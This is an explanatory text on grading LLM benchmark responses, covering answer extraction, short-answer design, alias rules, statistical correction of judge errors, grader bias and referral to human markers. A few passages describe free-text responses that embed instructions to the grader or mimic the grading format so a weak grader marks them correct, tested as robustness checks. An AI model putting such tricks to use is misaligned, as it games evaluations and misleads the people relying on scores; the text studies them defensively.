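If a model reasons freely before it gives a short answer, a program has to find that answer in the text. Prompts usually tell the model to end with a line such as "The answer is (C)", and the program searches for that pattern. If the model words the line differently, the program may find nothing, even when the answer is correct.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues counted these failures on multiple-choice tests. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the program found no answer.

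| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 25.2% | 16.1% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.1% | 21.2% | 12.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 0.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98.7% | 83.0% | 69.9% |

Failures are rare on easy questions for most models and far more common on hard ones. Larger models don't always fail less often. The larger Apertus model failed about four times as often on GPQA as the smaller one. If the benchmark counts missing answers as wrong, Apertus 70B can't score above 78.8% on GPQA, even if every answer it gives is correct.

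Other tests have far fewer failures. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.1% of responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had no answer that a program could extract. The program tried several patterns and, if none matched, took the last number in the response. This fallback finds a number in almost any response, but it can be the wrong one. For example, it extracts 3 from a response that ends "So she has 12 apples left, enough for 3 pies".

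A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that the extracted answers are right, so somebody has to read a sample. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did this for 500 responses and found that extraction succeeded for 98.7% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Of the failures, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in very long text, and 22% were broken output such as one character repeated endlessly. Most of these are real faults in the response, unlike a missing space or an unexpected phrase.

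Tests that ask for more than an answer can lose many more responses. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) also asked models how confident they were, and dropped an average of 17% of responses because a program could not find the answer or the confidence level. Some of these responses had the right content but never stated the answer explicitly.

Researchers treat missing answers in different ways, and the choice can greatly change a score. Suppose a model responds to 100 questions with ten options each. A program finds answers in 80 of the responses, 60 of them correct, but none in the other 20.

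- *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counts missing answers as wrong, though it reports them separately from wrong answers. The score would be 60%.
- *ABCD* (2026) picks an option at random, which would give 62% on average.
- *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* leaves out responses without an extractable answer, which would give 60 out of 80, or 75%.
- *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) has a small language model look for the answer when the patterns fail. If 15 of the 20 responses turn out to be correct, the score is also 75%.

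Counting missing answers as wrong makes sense if following instructions is part of the test. Leaving them out favours models that fail mainly on hard questions. Using a language model to find the answers recovers the most information, but it reintroduces a model whose errors need checking. Finding an answer in a text is still a smaller task than deciding whether it is correct.

Extraction errors can also look like an effect of the format. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a program repeatedly missed correct mathematical answers that models had surrounded with formatting symbols, so the formats appeared more harmful than they were. The measured loss shrank when the researchers switched to a matcher for those problems. Older estimates of format effects that relied on pattern matching may be too high for the same reason.

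### Questions with only one short answer

Test writers can restrict the question instead of the response. SimpleQA requires every question to have a single, indisputable answer, and so does BrowseComp, a test of searching the web. Models see no options and can reason and phrase their response freely.

A question with a one- or two-word answer can still test some understanding. "Why does the Moon show phases?" can't be answered well in one or two words, but "What phase is the Moon in when it lies roughly between the Earth and the Sun?" can be answered with "new moon". Someone who thinks the Earth's shadow causes the phases would probably say "full moon", because the shadow can't reach the Moon in that position. The question tests only one part of the explanation, so a writer would need several such questions to cover what a paragraph shows.

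Many questions from existing multiple-choice tests can't be used this way. Chandak and colleagues' filtering removed more than a third of GPQA-Diamond, and it would remove a little under three quarters of MMLU-Pro if the sample they checked by hand is typical.

Raman and colleagues used a simpler filter, which removed questions that were unfinished sentences or had phrases such as "Which of the following". It kept 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, but a program still could not mark some of those. One asks whether a state court should apply federal or state law, and each option gives a choice and a reason for it. A free-text answer could support the right choice with any of several sound arguments.

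The remaining questions lean toward science and mathematics, so a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in law will score better on the converted test than on the original, even if every answer is graded correctly. Writing new questions for the missing subjects would restore the balance of topics, but the test would still favour names, dates and definitions over arguments.

Filtering the questions can also affect how models rank. When Chandak and colleagues kept all the MMLU-Pro questions, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B ranked considerably lower without the answer options than with them. This did not happen on the filtered set. The unfiltered result is harder to interpret because that set includes questions that nobody could answer without options.

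### One-word answers still need equivalence rules

A question can have one correct answer that goes by several names. For "Which country left the European Union in 2020?", a grader should accept "United Kingdom", "UK" and "Britain", but "England" names only part of the country. "Great Britain" is common in everyday speech but strictly excludes Northern Ireland, so whoever writes the test has to decide whether to accept it.

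One list of names for the UK can't work for every question. "Great Britain" and "Britain" are right answers to "What is the largest island in the British Isles?", but "UK" is wrong. Quiz organisers make the same kinds of decision about aliases and detail.

Alves and Vermeersch's results show how much the number of accepted answers can matter. Their short answers came from SQuAD, where test questions have 1.7 distinct reference answers on average, and from a much smaller set of other questions. The program marked 81% of the answers correct, but only 74% of the same answers when it had one reference answer per SQuAD question. The change in the answer key caused the entire seven-point difference, even though the rule already allowed some extra words.

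For this reason, tests with short answers often still use a language model for grading. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses a program to compare multiple-choice letters and mathematical expressions, but has GPT-4.1 mark SimpleQA answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a small test with familiar names, a careful list of aliases can replace the language model. On a test with thousands of questions, somebody has to think of every acceptable form in advance or review the answers that the program rejects.

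### When restriction is worth its cost

Anyone can exactly repeat a comparison of option letters, but a hosted language model used for grading can change or disappear. Open-weight models reduce this problem because researchers can keep a copy, though researchers still need to use the same prompt and settings to reproduce the grades.

A multiple-choice test can cost more in total than a free-text test, even though it is cheaper to mark. All 17 models that Chandak and colleagues tested wrote longer responses when they saw options. They typically solved the problem first and, if their result was not on the list, tried again or examined each option in turn. With Llama 4 Scout as the matcher, free-text testing cost less overall.

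Comparing the chosen letter with the answer key doesn't require a grading model, so an answer can't be marked correct because the grader makes the same error or favours a familiar style. A language model may still have influenced the test by writing the options or the key. When there are few options, two models are also more likely to choose the same wrong one by chance.

Restricting answers also makes grading harder to manipulate. A matcher may accept a free-text response that is vague, names several candidates or includes instructions to the grader. A program that looks only for a letter ignores all of this. Chandak and colleagues suggest publishing a multiple-choice score next to the matched score, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only when a language model grades its answers.

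## Measuring a grader's errors and correcting the score

Researchers can get an accurate score from a grader that makes mistakes if they know how often it makes each kind. To find out, they have people mark a validation sample, a set of responses that the grader marks as well. Two figures from the sample describe the grader:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts. Strict errors lower it.
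- *Specificity* is the share of incorrect responses that the grader rejects. Lenient errors lower it.

The examples below use a sample of 300 responses, of which people mark 200 correct and 100 incorrect. The grader accepts 190 of the 200 correct responses, so its sensitivity is 0.95. It rejects 80 of the 100 incorrect ones, so its specificity is 0.80.

### Drawing and marking the sample

The simplest sample is a random draw from the responses that the benchmark will score. It should include responses from every model under test, because a grader's error rates can differ between models. But a random draw may contain too few incorrect responses. If a model is right 95% of the time, 300 responses include only about 15 incorrect ones, and each lenient error lowers the measured specificity by almost 7 percentage points.

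Researchers can instead mark more of the responses that are likely to reveal errors, as long as they correct for the imbalance. In their test of FactForm on 998 answers, Feng and colleagues had people mark all 167 answers on which the form disagreed with at least one of three matchers, plus 233 drawn at random from the other 831. Disagreements made up 42% of the marked answers but 17% of all answers, so each randomly drawn answer counted about 3.6 times as much as each disagreement (831/233). They also locked the grades before marking began, so they couldn't adjust the grader to fit the human verdicts.

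Human markers shouldn't see the grader's verdict, because they may agree with it when they are unsure. Suppose a grader accepts 20 of 100 incorrect responses, and the markers wrongly agree with it on 10 of those 20. They record only 90 incorrect responses, 80 of which the grader rejected, so the grader's specificity appears to be 0.89 instead of 0.80.

Feng and colleagues' markers also worked without the answer key. This takes longer, but it exposes mistakes and gaps in the key that would otherwise carry over into the corrected score.

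At least two people should mark each response independently, and a third can settle disagreements. Feng and colleagues also repeated their analysis using the first marker's verdict in all 44 disputes, and again using the second's. FactForm still met all the criteria they had set in advance, so its success did not depend on how the disputes were settled.

This works less well for complex answers. Thakur and colleagues point out that people often disagree on them. Labelling mistakes by people also make a good grader look worse than it is. Suppose two thirds of the responses are correct and people mislabel 5% of all responses at random. Even a perfect grader would then seem to have a specificity of only about 0.90, because nearly a tenth of the responses labelled incorrect would really be correct.

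### The correction formula

Let θ be the true share of correct responses and p the share that the grader accepts. The accepted responses include correct ones that the grader recognised and incorrect ones that it missed:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

Solving for θ gives the correction:

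true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader in the example accepts 70% of all responses. The true share of correct responses is then (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or 66.7%. As a check, if 66.7 of 100 responses are correct, the grader accepts 63.3 of those and 6.7 of the 33.3 incorrect ones, for a total of 70.

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for grading by language models. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat the grader's verdicts as correct or use rough fixes, such as combining the results of several prompts.

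The size and direction of the correction depend on the model's accuracy. With the error rates above, lenient and strict errors cancel out when a model is right 80% of the time. The grader overrates less accurate models and underrates more accurate ones. It would report 50% for a model whose true accuracy is 40%, and 91% for one whose true accuracy is 95%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the grader separates correct from incorrect responses. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often. If J is 0.75, a true difference of 10 points between two models appears as 7.5 points. Dividing by J restores the full difference but also magnifies any error in the inputs, so the result is useless when J is near 0.

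Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human verdicts and uses the grader only to adjust them:

estimate = human share in sample + w × (grader's share overall − grader's share in sample)

With w = 1, this subtracts the grader's average error from its score. In the example, people accept 66.7% of the sample and the grader accepts 70%, a difference of 3.3 points. If the grader accepts 71% of all responses, the estimate is 71 − 3.3 = 67.7%. A refined version, PPI++, chooses the w that makes the estimate most precise. For a poor grader, w is close to 0, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human verdicts.

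The formula can use an older sample with a different share of correct responses, provided that sensitivity and specificity have not changed, but prediction-powered inference needs a sample representative of the responses being scored. Lee and colleagues simulated a benchmark with a true accuracy of 50% and samples with accuracies from 25% to 75%. The formula's estimates were correct on average, but those from prediction-powered inference were not.

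*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a way to estimate error rates without any human marking, by comparing three or more imperfect graders. The method assumes that the graders err independently once the analysis accounts for features such as a question's difficulty. This assumption is risky for a panel of model graders, because language models share many mistakes. The paper recommends human labels when they are available and independence is doubtful.

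### When error rates differ between models

A single correction can mislead if the grader's error rates differ between models. For example, a grader related to one of two equally good models may mark more of that model's wrong answers as correct.

| | Unrelated model | Related model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Score from the grader | 70.0% | 73.3% |
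| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Corrected with the unrelated model's error rates | 66.7% | 71.1% |

The related model gains 3.3 undeserved points. Correcting both scores with the unrelated model's error rates increases this advantage to 4.4 points, because the formula divides it by 0.75. Applying the same correction to both models can therefore make a comparison less accurate than applying none.

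In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a severe case of this with real responses. Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 4 31B graded the answers that two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to MMLU-Pro questions. On biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead, Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 3's estimated lead, Gemma 4 as grader |
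|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The formula with shared error rates put the wrong model ahead by a wide margin, and its confidence intervals did not contain the true difference. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as the grader, they ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead.

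In the validation sample, the two graders' J values were only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3's biology answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Both graders had a lower J on Gemma 3's answers, so Gemma 4's relationship to Gemma 3 probably doesn't explain the difference.

A shared correction can produce a misleading comparison even when the diagnostics look good. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 to 8.9 points, with intervals that excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and stating whether the models share a correction. If J is low or differs between models, researchers should make a weaker claim instead of picking the method that gives the most convenient result.

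### How the human sample adds uncertainty

The sample only estimates the grader's error rates, so the corrected score is less certain than the number of graded responses suggests. Let n be the number of responses that the grader scores, and let the sample contain m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect responses. The variance of the corrected score is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

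The first term comes from the choice of test questions and the other two from the human sample. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The figures below are for the running example, with 3,000 graded responses and 300 human verdicts. They leave out the small adjustments that Lee and colleagues' full method makes for small samples.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
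|---|---|---|
| Grader's score, uncorrected | 70.0% | ±1.6 points |
| Formula, treating the error rates as exact | 66.7% | ±2.2 points |
| Formula, including uncertainty from the sample | 66.7% | ±4.9 points |
| Human verdicts alone | 66.7% | ±5.3 points |
| PPI++ | 66.7% | ±3.6 points |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value. Grading more responses with the model barely helps, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the formula's margin from 4.9 to 4.4 points. The formula is also hardly better than using the 300 human verdicts alone. PPI++ does better with the same data because it also uses the share of those 300 responses that humans judged correct, which the formula leaves out.

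In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals that included both sources of uncertainty contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, as they should. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies where the grader's errors cancelled out.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 human labels narrow the whole interval to less than 10 points. But the estimated accuracy there is 0%, and the interval can't extend below zero. A benchmark with mid-range scores will usually need more labels for the same precision.

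The formula beats human verdicts alone only if the grader is fairly accurate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 even in the most favourable case, when the model being graded is right half the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on chatbot comparisons, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

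### Why a weak judge saves few human labels

A better statistical method can't fully make up for a weak grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, correction can save at most half of the human labels. The proof makes four assumptions:

1. Every response is either correct or incorrect, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict.
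2. People mark a random sample of the responses.
3. The correction is right on average whatever the judge's error rates are, and it doesn't model how errors depend on the question.
4. The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right.

The proof's fourth assumption formalizes the idea that the judge is no better than the model. It makes most sense for tasks where judging a response is about as hard as producing one.

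The proof has two steps. First, let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. However many responses the judge marks, it can make each human label worth at most this many labels:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Second, the fourth assumption implies that ρ² is at most 0.5, so the result is at most 2. An estimate from 500 human labels and a judge is therefore at most as precise as one from 1,000 human labels alone.

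The limit makes sense because a judge that accepts every response already agrees with people as often as the model is right. A judge with no higher agreement may still provide some information, but only a limited amount. The table shows three judges that each make 10 errors on 100 responses from a model with 90% accuracy.

| Judge's errors | Score it reports | Worth of each human label |
|---|---|---|
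| Rejects 10 correct responses | 80% | 1.80 labels |
| Rejects 5 correct and accepts 5 incorrect | 90% | 1.25 labels |
| Accepts 10 incorrect responses | 100% | 1.00 label |

The strict judge's score is 10 points too low, but it saves the most human work because it catches every wrong response. The second judge's score is exactly right, but it saves much less work. Confirming that its errors cancel out takes nearly as many labels as measuring the model directly.

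When Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings were often well below the limit. With yes-or-no verdicts, each label was worth less than two labels used without a judge, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express its confidence helped, but each label was still worth less than two when the tested model was stronger than the judge.

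The fourth assumption may not hold when the grader has an answer key, because comparing two answers is usually easier than answering the question. Suppose a matcher has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.97, roughly the level that Chauhan and colleagues measured on short answers. If the model being graded is 70% accurate, each human label combined with the matcher's grades could be worth about 7 human labels used alone. If the model is 97% accurate, the matcher is no longer more accurate than the model, and each label is worth only about 1.9. The limit therefore returns as models approach a perfect score on a benchmark, even with a key.

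Incomplete answer keys also reduce the savings in human labels. When Feng and colleagues' yes-or-no matcher grades a model that is right 70% of the time, each human label is worth about 2.1 labels, only slightly more than with a judge that is no better than the model.

Researchers could avoid the third assumption by reusing error rates from earlier models. This requires fewer labels, but it risks the mistake Fiedler found, in which the correction for one model is wrong for another.

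### Where the errors fall

Two graders that make the same number of errors can lead to different decisions. Dorner and colleagues calculate that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of every model's responses, and nothing else is known about its errors, its score for a model can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 97% agreement, each score can be off by 3 percentage points, so the order of two models is certain only if their scores differ by more than 6 points.

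A language model can state how likely its answer is to be correct, and software can accept only answers with high enough confidence. Feng and colleagues studied the decision whether to use the stated confidence or adjust it first, for instance because the model is usually overconfident. Developers often compare these options by their Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

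A grading error affects this comparison only if the rules give the answer different confidence. Let a and b be the confidence under rules A and B, s the grader's score and Y the true outcome. The error then changes the difference between the rules' squared errors, A minus B, by:

−2 × (a − b) × (s − Y)

In one of their examples, the adjusted rule gave a correct answer a confidence of 0.72 and the unadjusted rule gave it 1.00. Exact match wrongly rejected the answer, and this error changes the comparison by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, in favour of the adjusted rule. If the grader had wrongly accepted an incorrect answer with the same confidences, the change would have been +0.56.

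Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers in a set of 141 and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so every error made lower confidence look better. The chosen rules had a Brier score 0.239 better than the unadjusted confidence when exact match graded the answers, but 0.103 worse when humans did. If software accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen rules would have rejected 57.4 more correct answers per 100 and only 7.8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the difference under human grading was only 0.017 and could have been chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

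To test whether the placement of errors also mattered, the researchers took a case in which a matcher's errors had led to the wrong rule. They shuffled those errors among similar answers, keeping their number and direction the same. The errors still led to the wrong rule in only 8.2% of the shuffles.

Running a grader several times and averaging its scores reduces random errors but not consistent ones. For example, a matcher that always rejects correct answers missing from the key will mark them wrong in each run, so the average will be wrong too.

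### A regression for grader bias

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a grader errs but not what causes the errors. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a method from the UK AI Security Institute, use regression to separate possible causes. For yes-or-no verdicts, a simple version predicts the log-odds of acceptance, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection:

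log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃ × grader × model

*Grader* is 0 for a person and 1 for the language model, and *model* is 0 for the unrelated model and 1 for the related one. β₁ measures how much more lenient the language model is than people when grading the unrelated model, and β₂ measures how people rate the related model compared with the unrelated one. β₃ measures any extra leniency the language model shows toward the related model.

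For the two models above, people accept 66.7% of each model's responses, while the grader accepts 70.0% of the unrelated model's responses and 73.3% of its relative's. This gives β₁ = 0.15 (the grader is generally too lenient), β₂ = 0 (the models are equally good) and β₃ = 0.16 (the grader is even more lenient toward its relative).

Other terms can test for other kinds of bias:

| Question | What to add to the regression |
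|---|---|
| Does the grader favour its own responses? | An interaction between grader and model |
| Is one grader stricter than another? | A separate effect for each grader |
| Does the grader prefer long responses? | The length of the response |
| Are some questions harder than others? | An effect for each question |
| Do graders disagree more on certain questions? | An interaction between grader and question |

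Dubois and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect and can account for several verdicts sharing a grader or question. Their main example uses scores from 1 to 10. *LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute's short summary of the method, notes that it also works for yes-or-no verdicts and for counts, such as the number of mistakes in a response.

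The worked examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how to apply the method but not how biased real graders are. The regression also needs human verdicts to distinguish favouritism from quality. Without them, it can only show that one grader scores a model higher than other graders do.

Whether a bias is large enough to matter depends on the purpose of the test. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention that treats effects between −0.18 and 0.18 on the log-odds scale as negligible. The undeserved 3.3-point lead above falls within that range, since β₃ is 0.16. A benchmark that ranks models whose scores differ by only a point or two needs a much narrower range.

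### Checks with blank and perfect answers

Before paying people to mark a sample, researchers can test a grader on responses whose correct verdict is obvious. The grader should reject every blank response and accept the reference answer. Lin's graders passed both tests.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, used Qwen 2.5 72B to mark school science answers against a reference answer and marking criteria. They replaced students' answers with empty responses, such as "I don't know", an instruction to mark the answer correct, or an imitation of the grading format. The grader rejected more than 90% of these replacements. In some failures, it treated the single word "solution" as an answer and filled in the missing reasoning from the reference answer.

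These checks are good at finding broken prompts and graders that are easy to trick. They can't replace the human sample, because a grader that rejects "I don't know" may still accept a plausible wrong answer. Specificity estimated from these checks would be too high.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

People can also grade the answers that are hardest for a grader. Deng and colleagues ran their grader 10 times on each answer and kept its verdict only if enough runs agreed. The other answers would go to a person.

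| Grading scale | Agreement required | Share the grader keeps | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | Low | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Correct or incorrect | High | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | Low | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five categories | High | 54.0% | 64.1% |

On the two-way scale, the stricter rule referred another 12.6% of the answers to people. The figures imply that the grader would have been right on only about 52% of those, so disagreement between runs did identify hard cases. If people marked all the referred answers correctly, overall accuracy would rise from about 78% to 84%.

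However, most of the errors remained. The grader gave wrong verdicts on about 16% of all answers, and its runs mostly gave the same verdict on these answers.

If a matcher's answer key is incomplete, it may be better to have people check every response it rejects. With Feng and colleagues' yes-or-no matcher and a model that is right 70% of the time, people would check about 43 of every 100 responses, and about one error would remain. This is a lot of work for a large benchmark, but people need to check each distinct answer to a question only once, and they can add the correct ones to the key.

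Referring responses to humans also changes how to calculate the score. Leaving out the referred responses would favour models whose wrong answers are hard to grade, so the score has to include the human verdicts on those responses. The grader's error rates should come from a sample of the responses it did not refer, since those are easier to grade than the full set. The final score is the average of the share humans marked correct among the referred responses and the corrected share of correct answers among the rest, weighted by the number of responses in each group.
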